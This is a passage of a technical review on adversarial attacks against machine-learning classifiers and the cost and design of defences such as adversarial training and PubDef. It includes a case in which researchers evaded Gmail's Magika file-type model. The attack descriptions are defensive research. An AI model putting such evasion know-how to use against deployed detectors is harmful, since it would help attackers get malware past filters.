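New legal duties may lead to better records. Bieringer and colleagues expect organisations to report more incidents themselves once laws such as the EU's AI Act require it. Pustozerova and colleagues write that the duty to report serious incidents with high-risk AI systems applies from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Even when the reporting duty applies, a phishing page that slips past a filter would probably not count as a serious incident.

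Past records are also weak evidence of how attackers would respond to better defences. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute the current pattern to the success of simple tactics. If attackers choose the easiest method that works, a detector that stops every old trick gives them a reason to try an optimised attack, which becomes easier whenever somebody publishes a tool that automates it. This is plausible, but none of the studies above followed attackers before and after a defence improved. The prediction also gives defenders a sensible order of work, since blocking simple methods helps immediately and optimised attacks matter more afterwards.

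Pustozerova and colleagues nevertheless favour acting before such attacks become common, because of the damage the attacks could do. Their argument is stronger for a system that controls access to a network, where a single undetected attack could be serious, than for a film-review classifier, where one would do little harm.

### When the parameters are public

A company can unintentionally give attackers white-box access. Gmail uses Magika, the public file-type model described earlier, to help send attachments to the right malware scanner. When research for *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* began, the published parameters were the same as those in Gmail, so anyone could compute an attack on an exact copy of the deployed model.

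With Google's permission, the researchers altered a few bytes in files of seven common types. The files still worked, but Magika misidentified most of them. In a test between their own accounts, the researchers also got a malicious document through Gmail's entire detection process, which required evading other checks besides Magika. Nothing suggests that criminals had done the same.

The case shows that an optimised attack can be the easiest option. Hiding malware from a specialised scanner normally takes a lot of work, and the attack avoided much of it by sending the file to the wrong scanner. Extra layers of defence help when an attacker has to defeat all of them, but here one model's mistake kept the file away from the scanner best able to catch it.

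Public parameters may matter for many other systems. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents said they took models from third parties and trained them further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can use it to compute a transfer attack on the final model, even if the final model is secret. The 4.1% figure for white-box access does not count such cases. The survey does not show how many of the original models were public or how well attacks on them would transfer.

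The researchers did not pursue adversarial training for Magika, partly because even a small loss of clean accuracy would affect millions of Gmail users. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports that Gmail instead adopted a private model that scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before classifying them. Scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file. An attacker who had trained 512 substitute models succeeded against the private model only about 20% of the time, even after changing 50 bytes. Someone who obtained both the private model and its key could still defeat it.

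## When the accuracy cost is worth paying

Magika's developers decided against adversarial training after weighing a small loss of accuracy on millions of ordinary files against a larger loss on a few hostile ones. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris make the same comparison for organisations in general. They conclude that most have no immediate need for robust models, because attacks are unlikely and changes to the rest of the system can often reduce the risk at lower cost.

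### The break-even point

In their cost model, A is the accuracy of an ordinary model, z is the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p is the share of all inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n and an error caused by an attack costs c_a. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. The robust model resists every attack, but it still gets attacked inputs wrong at its usual error rate, 1 − A + z. The two models cost the same when

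$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a p(1-A+z)$$

The first term on each side is the cost of errors on ordinary inputs, and the second is the cost of errors on attacked ones. Collecting terms gives

$$c_a\, p\,(A - z) \;=\; c_n (1-p)\, z$$

The left side is the harm the robust model prevents on attacked inputs, and the right side is the harm it adds through extra errors on ordinary ones. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to z = pA. For a model with 95% accuracy that faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, the robust version can therefore lose at most 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. Few adversarially trained image classifiers lose so little accuracy.

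Raff and colleagues also argue that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, and that the robust version would then be too inaccurate to be useful. But in their equation the tolerable loss of accuracy, pA, rises with the ordinary model's accuracy, A, which implies that robustness helps most when that model is most accurate. Their advice therefore depends on attacks being rare and on attack errors doing about as much harm as ordinary ones.

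They accept that the second condition often fails. When a bank's model wrongly approves an ordinary loan, the bank may get the money back from the borrower or through a court. A criminal who planned the error may already have moved the money to a country that will not help recover it. If an attack error costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the tolerable loss of accuracy in the example above rises from 0.95 points to 8.7.

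### A defence that stops only some attacks

Real robust models do not resist every attack. Suppose that a robust model stops a share s of attacks that would all have succeeded against the ordinary model, and that an attack error costs r times as much as an ordinary error. Measured in ordinary errors, the robust model saves r·p·s per input and adds (1 − p)z. It is worth using when

$$z \;<\; \frac{r\,p\,s}{1-p}$$

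At r = 1, this is equivalent to a rule in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* by Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), who advise against defending a model if the attacker controls at most z/(z + s) of its inputs. Their rule has no cost ratio and Raff and colleagues' equation has no s, so the combined formula appears in neither paper.

Samsinger and colleagues estimated that the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues breaks even when about 17% of inputs are attacked. Among several models trained by Shafahi and colleagues, they found that the ordinary model was best if attacks made up less than about 10% of inputs, a mildly robust one was best between 10% and 30%, and a more robust one was best above 30%. A defender can therefore choose how robust a model to use based on how common attacks are.

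The CIFAR-10 l-infinity models in *VanillaBench* have a mean accuracy loss of 7.59 points and a mean robust accuracy of 53.4%, so z = 0.0759 and s = 0.534. With these values, adversarial training is worth the accuracy loss if attacks exceed about 12.4% of inputs at r = 1, 1.4% at r = 10 and 0.14% at r = 100. These thresholds only illustrate the formula, because z and s were measured on small photographs under white-box attack. A company would have to measure both on its own system, against the attackers it expects. It would also need to estimate p, which is very uncertain given the records of real attacks.

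In this formula, the break-even share depends heavily on the attack used in training. In the Windows malware tests of Li and colleagues, training with the realistic attack on recent programs lowered ordinary detection by 0.3 points and raised detection under that attack by 7.8. If every missed program does equal harm, this training reduces total harm once attackers use the realistic attack on more than about 4% of their malware. PGD training lowered ordinary detection by 12.8 points and raised detection under the realistic attack by 2.7 at best, so its break-even share is about 83%. Both break-even shares are rough, because the detection rates with and without an attack cover different sets of malware.

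### What the calculation leaves out

Training a robust model costs more. Raff and colleagues write that training an ordinary model costs up to $100,000 and that a robust one can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. That seems high for the standard method, which with seven PGD steps takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, although larger networks and generated training data increase the total. Their equation that includes training costs has a sign error, so it is safer to extend the formula above to include them.

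Suppose an ordinary error costs $1, r is 100 and p is 0.2%. With the benchmark values, the robust model saves about 3 cents per input. If training it costs $800,000 instead of $100,000, the model has to process about 22.5 million inputs to recover the extra $700,000. If training costs 1,000 times the ordinary $100,000, the model has to process about 3.2 billion. A company that retrains every few months has to pay the extra cost each time.

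The formula also treats p and s as fixed, although attackers can respond to a defence. In the model of Samsinger and colleagues, an attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds

$$\frac{\text{cost of an attempt} + \text{penalty for failing}}{\text{reward for succeeding} + \text{penalty for failing}}$$

If an attempt costs $0.50, a failure costs another $1 and a success earns $1.50, the attacker breaks even when 60% of attempts succeed. A robust model that is fooled by 46.6% of attacks would then deter the attacker completely. If a success earns $10, the break-even rate drops to about 14% and the attacks continue. Samsinger and colleagues expect the real break-even rate to be close to zero, because attempts are cheap and failures usually go unpunished.

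A determined attacker may instead try again with a different input. If each attempt independently has a 46.6% chance of success, at least one of three succeeds about 85% of the time. The table shows how such responses change the break-even share for a model that loses 7.59 points of accuracy. It counts each attacker once, however many attempts he makes.

| Attacker | Share of attackers the robust model stops | Break-even share at r = 1 | Break-even share at r = 100 |
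|---|---|---|---|
| Makes one attempt | 53.4% | 12.4% | 0.14% |
| Makes up to three attempts | 15.2% | 33% | 0.50% |
| Gives up when he learns of the defence | 100% | 7.1% | 0.08% |

Attackers may also be weaker than the formula assumes. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time against undefended models. Even a defence that stopped all those attacks would lower the success rate by only 33 points, so at r = 1 attacks would have to make up about 19% of inputs to justify the same loss of accuracy. Attackers may instead be stronger than the defender planned for. In tests on financial data in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022), an attacker with a budget of 1,000 still made a high profit from a model trained against attackers with a budget of 10.

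*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) finds that a defender who faces an adaptive attacker must choose its classification rule at random rather than commit to one model. Samsinger and colleagues also find conditions under which both sides do best to randomise. They doubt that this matters much in practice, because a small change in either side's behaviour gives the other a reason to stop randomising.

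Another omission is that attack errors can be correlated. Ordinary errors are usually scattered, but an attacker who finds one input that works may be able to reuse it until somebody notices. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a criminal repeats a $1,000 fraud 10,000 times. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, the same as from 100 separate frauds, but a single loss of $10 million could ruin a small lender. *Hacking AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that machine-learning flaws often cannot be patched like ordinary software, so fixing the weakness may also take time. *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a range of possible losses instead of calculating one expected cost, so its results show rare, very large losses.

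Irreversible errors are harder to include, because no sum of money makes up for a death. For these errors, r still depends on how much worse the attack errors are than the extra ordinary errors. A medical classifier's ordinary errors can kill patients too, and a robust version would make more of them, so r may be close to 1 when both kinds of error are fatal. Setting r extremely high just because attack errors can kill would ignore those extra deaths and justify almost any loss of accuracy.

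### Changing the system instead

Raff and colleagues would rather reduce the number of attacks that reach the model. Developers can restrict who can use the model, for example by requiring a credit card or an access key, so that getting access is harder than fooling the model. Simple handwritten rules can reject some inputs before they reach the model. Regular retraining makes an attack outdated, although quarterly retraining still leaves an attacker months to use it. They admit that such measures can inconvenience users and create work for operators.

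These measures can supplement adversarial training, but they can also make it not worthwhile. With the benchmark values and r = 100, a robust model is worth the lost accuracy if attacks make up 0.2% of inputs. If a sign-up requirement drives away half the attackers, the share falls to about 0.1% and the robust model no longer is.

Secrecy can also help a defender. Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues (2024), in *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured accuracy, robustness and computation for 300 combinations of models and attacks, then calculated what a rational attacker and defender would do. The defender would hide as much as possible about the system. They also found that attacks needing little computation, such as transfer attacks with only a few steps, could be rational, so a defender should test against these as well as the strongest attack.

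Raff and colleagues recommend that every organisation check a random sample of its model's predictions against careful human labels. Sometimes this check is enough to show whether adversarial training is worthwhile. If a large sample shows that an ordinary model is wrong on 5% of inputs, successful attacks cannot make up much more than 5% of inputs, which is well below the 12.4% break-even share at r = 1. At r = 100 the break-even share is only 0.14%, so the auditors would have to distinguish attacks from ordinary errors. If they found no attacks in a random sample of 3,000 inputs, they could be 95% confident that the share was below 0.1%, provided that they could recognise every attack.

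Raff and colleagues support their argument with eight publicly documented cases. In the costliest, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face-recognition check and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Training on small pixel changes would probably not have stopped them. Raff and colleagues suggest using fingerprints instead or, better, registration in person followed by a cryptographic key. In another case, researchers fooled face recognition with a printed sticker on a hat. A person could crop out the sticker before running the system, and the sticker might attract attention the wearer wanted to avoid.

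The cases make a good argument for examining the whole system before retraining the model, but Raff and colleagues chose the remedies by judgement and did not test them. They also rated different attackers by judgement, without testing the ratings. They put the probability of a white-box attack at about zero for an average company, reasoning that an attacker with that much access usually has easier options. The Gmail case is an exception because the model's parameters were already public. Still, the security expert Bruce Schneier supports their general point in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, where he writes that insecure software will be the likely route of attack for most machine-learning systems.

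### Where robust models are worth building

One of the eight cases did call for a robust model. The antivirus company Cylance combined a machine-learning detector with a list of features that marked files as harmless. Researchers worked out the list from the product and added text from the list to malicious files, and the detector classified them as harmless. Access controls could not have prevented this, because anyone can install antivirus software at home and study it. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies.

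They also recommend robust models as a second line of defence after a data theft that could give attackers white-box access. They advise three kinds of organisation to prioritise robustness: those where a successful attack would be very lucrative, such as banks; those that supply models for other companies to build on; and governments and their suppliers. In the formula, banks and governments have a high p, a high r or both. A weakness in a supplied model can spread to every customer, and the formula omits this kind of correlated failure.

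Even these organisations should first list their models and the plausible attacks on each, then make only the riskiest models robust. Raff and colleagues add that defences built with knowledge of the specific problem can be much more robust than general ones and cost less. They suggest that everyone else plan for robustness in the long term, as attackers run out of easier options.

### When the law requires robustness

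A provider with a legal duty to secure its system cannot ignore adversarial attacks just because a defence would cost more than it saves. In the European Commission's text, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must take measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate", and those measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Evidence that such attacks are unlikely could still affect which measures are appropriate.

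The article does not require adversarial training. It also mentions detecting and responding to attacks, and it allows backup systems and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so one that chooses adversarial training could not easily hide a large loss of accuracy from customers. It is unclear how much robustness is enough. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in these provisions and call for closer links between the legal terms and machine-learning research.

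The EU has postponed this duty and other requirements through an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The delay was partly meant to give companies the necessary technical standards and guidelines before the requirements take effect, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

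## Training objectives for stated attackers

In standard adversarial training, the trainer chooses the perturbation set, but the assumed attacker always knows the whole model and finds the worst change in that set. Several later methods change the objective to represent a more specific attacker. Some broaden the changes the attacker can make, while others limit the attacker's knowledge or control. How well each method protects a system depends on what happens when a real attacker differs from the assumed one.

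### Several kinds of change at once

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained models on several perturbation sets together. For each training picture, they ran one attack per set and combined the results in one of two ways:

$$\text{worst case:}\;\; \min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_i \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}_i} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Bigr] \qquad \text{average:}\;\; \min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}_i} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Bigr]$$

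Worst-case training uses only the altered picture with the highest loss, while average training uses all of them. According to *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022), the worst-case objective assumes an attacker who uses the most damaging kind of change on each input, and the average objective assumes one who picks a kind at random.

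A model's average accuracy across attack types can be very different from its worst-case accuracy. If a model has 90% robust accuracy against noise and 10% against rotation, the average is 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them will succeed at least 90% of the time. Someone trying to get a file past a filter will choose the attack most likely to work, so the worst case suits most security problems better. The average suits a population of attackers who can each use only one type of attack.

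Tramèr and Boneh also proved that robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to another. They considered two attackers on the Tsipras task, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. One attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, and the other can make changes whose absolute sizes total at most 2 (an l1 limit). No classifier can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attackers.

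With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the l1 attacker can use the whole budget to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, a change of 2. Reversing the weak features would take a total change of 600. Under this attack, a classifier that uses only the weak features keeps about 99.9% accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature falls to zero. Only the strong feature is safe against the l-infinity attacker, as shown earlier.

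Real images are less extreme. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used perturbation limits of 4/255 in the l-infinity norm and 7.84 in the l1 norm, and tested each model on 1,000 images.

| Training | Robust accuracy, worse attack on each picture | Robust accuracy, mean of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| l-infinity only | 16.4% | 44.9% |
| l1 only | 53.1% | 60.0% |
| Both, average | 59.4% | 62.5% |
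| Both, worst case | 61.1% | 64.1% |

The best single-attack models scored 71.0% against l-infinity and 66.2% against l1. A model that matched both could score at most 66.2% in the middle column, so defending against both attacks lowered the score by about five points. The difference between the two ways of combining attacks is small enough to be due to chance. Training time grows in proportion to the number of perturbation sets, because each one requires its own search.

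The worst-case model still covers only attackers who use one kind of change per picture. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who splits the permitted change between two kinds, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted noise. For a model trained on l-infinity noise and on small rotations and shifts, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%, although clean accuracy was 98.9%, only half a point below an ordinary model's.

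Splitting the budget between l-infinity and l1 noise lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. A linear model shows why. If a full l-infinity attack lowers the score by *a* and a full l1 attack by *b*, a split attack lowers it by a weighted average of *a* and *b*, which is never more than the larger one. Rotation moves features instead of adding to them, so this limit does not apply.

Training on l-infinity, l1 and l2 noise together failed on MNIST. The model learned to ignore pixels below a certain brightness, which blocks small changes to dark pixels. A larger change to a single pixel can cross that threshold, but the gradient is zero below the threshold, so the l1 and l2 attacks used in training did not find such changes. Gradient-free attacks reduced the model's accuracy to 52%. PGD training on several norms can therefore produce obfuscated gradients.

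Later methods change how training combines the attacks. MSD, from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), builds a single altered picture. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) describes it as taking whichever kind of step raises the loss most at each point in the search. More recently, Wang and colleagues extended their Generalist method to several norms. One version adds a copy of the network trained on l2 attacks to the copies trained on unaltered pictures and l-infinity attacks. They report that it beats existing methods on the tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness, and on robustness across the two norms. Neither method's training objective includes an attacker who rotates the picture.

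### Changes that people do not notice

A trainer could avoid listing kinds of change by limiting how different the altered picture looks. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) does this with LPIPS, which runs two pictures through a neural network and measures how much the network's internal activity differs between them. The search for the worst case then covers every picture x′ within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original:

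$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{x' :\, d(x, x') \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x', y)\Bigr]$$

where d is the LPIPS distance. The assumed attacker may alter the picture by any method as long as it looks nearly the same. The paper reports that this set closely approximates the changes people cannot see, and that models trained on it also resist kinds of attack left out of training.

A perceptual distance is better than a pixel norm for describing an attacker who has to avoid notice. It should be small for a one-pixel shift, for instance. However, LPIPS is the output of a neural network, so it can be inaccurate for some pictures, and an attacker may find changes that look small to a person but have a large LPIPS distance. Many attackers, such as the boxing pirate, also don't need to hide their changes.

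### Most changes instead of every change

*Probabilistic robustness* drops the requirement that a model withstand every permitted change. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, covers it in a chapter on balancing average and worst-case performance. The trainer draws changes at random from the perturbation set and chooses a tolerance ρ, the share of them that may go wrong. The objective replaces the maximum loss with the loss that only a share ρ of the changes exceed:

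$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf\bigl\{\, t : \Pr_\delta\bigl(L(\theta, x+\delta, y) > t\bigr) \le \rho \,\bigr\}\Bigr]$$

At ρ = 0 this is practically the standard objective, and at ρ = 0.5 the model trains on the median loss.

Two invented models show how the two standards can disagree. Model A fails on 0.5% of the changes to each picture. Model B withstands every change to 60% of the pictures but fails on 10% of the changes to each of the others. By the worst-case standard, A has a robust accuracy of zero and B has 60%. If the standard tolerates failure on 1% of the changes to a picture, A scores 100% and B still scores 60%. A also classifies 99.5% of randomly altered pictures correctly, compared with 96% for B.

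Probabilistic robustness is a weaker requirement, so it leaves more room for clean accuracy, especially when inputs have many values. In the linear example at the start, a picture needs a score of 0.96 to withstand the worst change, but only about 0.04 to withstand 99% of random changes in which each value moves up or down by epsilon. Training therefore has to push pictures only about 1/24 as far from the boundary.

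Probabilistic robustness gives little protection against an attacker who can search. Anyone able to compute the gradient can find the few changes that cause errors, and even an attacker who guesses at random has about a 50% chance of success against model A after 139 tries. Probabilistic robustness is a reasonable aim for camera noise and other variation that nobody controls, or for an attacker who gets one try and cannot predict its effect. A defender who faces repeated attempts would need a much smaller ρ.

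### Separate goals for attacker and defender

Standard adversarial training is a *zero-sum game*, in which the attacker maximizes the same loss L that the defender minimizes. A real attacker wants the model to give a wrong answer, but with three or more classes, the input change that raises the loss most may leave the answer correct.

An attack that maximises the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, can miss a change to the input that makes the model wrong. Suppose one change gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each. The model is still right, and the loss is 0.92. Another change gives the correct class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.55, which makes the model wrong but gives a loss of 0.80. The attack selects the first change because its loss is higher, so the model trains on that input instead of the one it misclassifies.

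The non-zero-sum formulation, which Robey also covers, gives the attacker a separate objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)\bigr], \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}\; \max_{j \ne y}\; \bigl[f_j(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta)\bigr]$$

Here f_j is the model's score for class j. The attacker looks for the change that puts a wrong class furthest ahead of the correct one, and the defender minimises the ordinary loss on the changed picture. Doing the attacker's search directly requires a separate search for each wrong class, which means nine per picture on CIFAR-10.

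This formulation corrects the attacker's goal, but the attacker still knows the model and can use the whole perturbation set. Adopting it therefore adds no risk for the defender, but there is also little reason to expect it to remove an accuracy loss that comes from defending against such a strong attacker. With only two classes, both objectives lead to the same perturbation.

### Attacks borrowed from other models

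A transfer attacker computes changes to an input on a model other than the target, which gives the trainer more options. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) first used such attacks in training, to fix a flaw in the fast one-step method. A network trained on one-step attacks against itself can reduce its loss either by becoming robust or by developing a loss surface so curved that a single step fails to find an effective attack. An Inception v3 network trained this way misclassified 26.6% of ImageNet pictures under a one-step attack computed on itself, but 36.3% when the attack was computed on an undefended Inception v4.

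Their remedy was to generate some of the attacked pictures with other, already trained networks, because the network in training cannot weaken those attacks by changing its own gradient. Half the pictures in each batch were attacked, and each batch used either the current network or one of the fixed ones to generate the attacks.

The figures below are for Inception ResNet v2, another network design. Robust accuracy is its lowest accuracy across attacks with an l-infinity limit of 16/256, generated on networks kept out of training.

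| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4% | 55.6% |
| One-step attacks on itself | 80.2% | 65.5% |
| Attacks on itself and on other networks | 79.8% | 73.0% |

The last model lost only 0.6 points of clean accuracy. It won the first round of a 2017 competition against 69 other defences, with an average accuracy of 95.3% against the attacks other teams submitted. It was not robust to multi-step white-box attacks.

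The protection against transfer attacks did not last either. In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues report that better transfer attacks had reduced their most robust ImageNet model to 22% accuracy at nearly the same limit. The new attacks were still made using other models, so the attacker had the same access as in the original test but better methods.

The original test also used only undefended networks as sources. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, compared nine transfer attacks across 181 models and found that an attacker does better with a source that matches the target. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, even the least effective defended source lowered accuracy by an average of 4.6 points more than undefended sources. On ImageNet the difference was 1.7 points. *RobustBlack* (2024)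 reports a similar average advantage of 6.4 points against robust targets. A test that uses only undefended sources can therefore overstate a defence, and Fenaux and colleagues found cases in which it understated the damage by a factor of up to 3.73.

### PubDef and the choice among public models

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence designed entirely around transfer attacks. The assumed attacker has full access to every public model for the same task and may use any known attack on them, but cannot train a model or query the target repeatedly to improve an attack. *PubDef* relies on keeping the parameters secret to stop white-box attackers and on software that detects repeated queries to stop query-based ones.

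One paper treats defense against attacks from public models as a game. The attacker chooses a public source model and an attack method, and the defender chooses a model to deploy. In a small version with four source models and PGD as the only attack method, the defender trained four specialists, each on attacks from one source. Each specialist did well against attacks from its own source and worse against the others, so the defender had to choose among them at random to prevent the attacker from predicting which one was deployed. When both sides played optimally, average accuracy was 73.0%.

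A single model trained on all four attacks in equal proportions did much better, scoring between 90.4% and 96.3% against each. The full method, PubDef, therefore trains one network on unaltered pictures and a mixture of attacks:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L(\theta, x_i, y)\Bigr]$$

Here x_i is the picture altered by attack i on a public model, and π_i is the weight on that attack. The standard objective requires a new search for changes whenever the parameters θ change, but PubDef uses the same altered pictures throughout training. Choosing one attack at random at each step usually worked about as well as more elaborate weightings.

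The choice of source models mattered more. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted public models into four groups by training: ordinary, l-infinity adversarial, l2 adversarial, and training against common corruptions such as blur. They used one source model from each group for CIFAR-10, and one from each group except l2 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For testing, they combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods and reported accuracy under the most successful of the 264 combinations. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

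| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 / 0.0 | 81.5 / 0.0 | 80.4 / 0.0 |
| White-box adversarial training | 85.3 / 68.8 | 68.8 / 32.8 | 63.0 / 36.2 |
| PubDef | 96.1 / 88.6 | 76.2 / 50.8 | 78.6 / 63.0 |

On CIFAR-10, PubDef lost 0.2 points of clean accuracy, compared with 11 for the white-box method, and was nearly 20 points more robust to transfer attacks. Half of the source models in this test were robust, so the test avoids the weakness of the ensemble test. PubDef also withstood most attacks it had not trained on. Its robust accuracy against all 264 attacks was lower than against the few used in training by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet.

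The comparison is less reliable for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Unlike the CIFAR-10 list, the lists of source models for these datasets appear to include the same published networks that served as the white-box baselines. Unless the researchers left those pairings out, the baselines faced attacks computed on their own parameters, which a company's private model would not. The ImageNet baseline's score of 36.2% is consistent with this, since a similar ResNet-50 scored 35% under a white-box attack in the experiments described earlier. For CIFAR-100, a fairer comparison may be with TRS, a defence that combines several networks to resist transfer attacks. With adversarial training added, TRS reached 39.1%, about 12 points below PubDef.

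### Why PubDef loses less accuracy

In the linear example, a white-box attacker lowers the score by 0.96 because he matches the sign of every weight. A transfer attacker has to use the signs of his own model's weights. If 60% of these match the target's, the changes that lower the score outnumber those that raise it by 20% of the total, and the score drops by 0.19. If half of them match, the score doesn't drop.

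White-box training has to reduce the sum of the absolute weights, including those on weak features that help classify ordinary pictures. Training against a transfer attacker only has to make the weights align less with those of the public source models, so the network can keep using many weak features if it combines them differently from those models.

Deep networks are not linear, but the results for white-box attacks fit this explanation. PGD with enough steps reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%. The fragile features are evidently still there, and PubDef only makes them harder for an attacker to find using another model.

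Reusing the altered pictures also saves computation. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 passes through the training data, plus the one-time work of computing the attacks, take about half as long as white-box adversarial training. A company that trains several versions of a model can use the same altered pictures for all of them.

### When the attacker does more than transfer

PubDef needs an additional defence against attackers who can query the model. Sitawarin and colleagues tested it against the Square Attack in combination with an existing defence that adds random noise to each input. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, then accuracy under a 1,000-query attack. Noise levels are standard deviations.

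| Training | No noise | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 / 0.2 | 92.0 / 53.2 | 89.2 / 66.2 |
| White-box adversarial training | 85.3 / 67.3 | 85.2 / 76.5 | 85.0 / 78.9 |
| PubDef | 96.1 / 8.8 | 92.6 / 75.6 | 88.9 / 79.8 |

Without noise, PubDef offers almost no protection after 1,000 queries. The stronger noise makes it slightly more robust than white-box training, but shrinks its advantage in clean accuracy from 10.8 points to 3.9. A defender who expects both transfer and query attacks should therefore expect to lose more than 0.2 points. An attacker with many more queries could also average out some of the noise, as Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients to defeat random defences. If the system can recognise repeated queries, blocking them instead of adding noise might preserve more clean accuracy.

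The defence also weakens if the attacker uses a kind of source model that the defender left out of training. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the l2 source lowered robust accuracy by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption source lowered it by 31.7. Attacks computed on several public models at once were no stronger than the best single-model attack, although the researchers tried only a simple way of combining models.

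Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough money might bypass PubDef by collecting data, training a private model and computing transfer attacks on it. They also acknowledge that users can extract the parameters of a model that runs on their own devices. They suggest malware detection as a good use for PubDef because a failed attack exposes the attacker at once. That may be true for a scanner on a company's servers, but not for antivirus software that a criminal can install and test privately, as researchers did with Cylance's product.

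### Training only on feasible inputs

For programs, network traffic and other structured data, a trainer can replace the usual perturbation set with the changes an attacker could really make:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{t \in \mathcal{T}(x)} L\bigl(\theta,\, \varphi(t(x)),\, y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here x is the object, 𝒯(x) is the set of edits that leave it valid and still useful to the attacker, and φ is the software that extracts its features. The AIMED and MalGuise attacks search this kind of set, and the earlier malware experiments show that training on these attacks can succeed where PGD training fails.

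For tables of data, a training attack should switch between whole categories during its search and keep only valid results. A simpler method is to run an ordinary attack and repair its output. The evaluation software of Silva and colleagues does this by rounding values that must be whole numbers and, for each category, setting the highest column to 1 and the others to 0. This is useful for testing but can waste a training step. Suppose a connection uses the first of two protocols, so its columns are 1 and 0, and the attack changes them to 0.7 and 0.4. The repair turns them back into 1 and 0. If nothing else has changed, the model trains on the original input and learns nothing about the attack.

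The size limit needs as much care as the list of valid changes. Silva and colleagues treat an altered input as plausible if its distance from the original is below the sum of 2 for every category and the median absolute value of every numerical feature. This limit describes what is typical in the data, which may have little to do with an attacker's effort. Sending ten times as many bytes might take him little effort, while changing the protocol might stop his attack from working. A limit on the attacker's spending would be closer to the real constraint, if the defender can estimate it. The financial experiment mentioned earlier shows the danger of underestimating the attacker's budget.

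### Whether a narrow defence is worth having

Critics of these methods can point out that a narrow defence reveals which attacks to try next. PubDef fails completely against white-box attacks, and a detector trained on one set of edits may miss a program altered with a different set. Earlier defences have also been broken, which is another reason for suspicion.

Sitawarin and colleagues reply that PubDef stops attacks that are especially easy to carry out and that other protections do not prevent, while leaving ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. A defence can be useful without stopping every attacker. Unlike the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, PubDef was not presented as robust to white-box attacks, so its failure against them does not refute the paper's claims.

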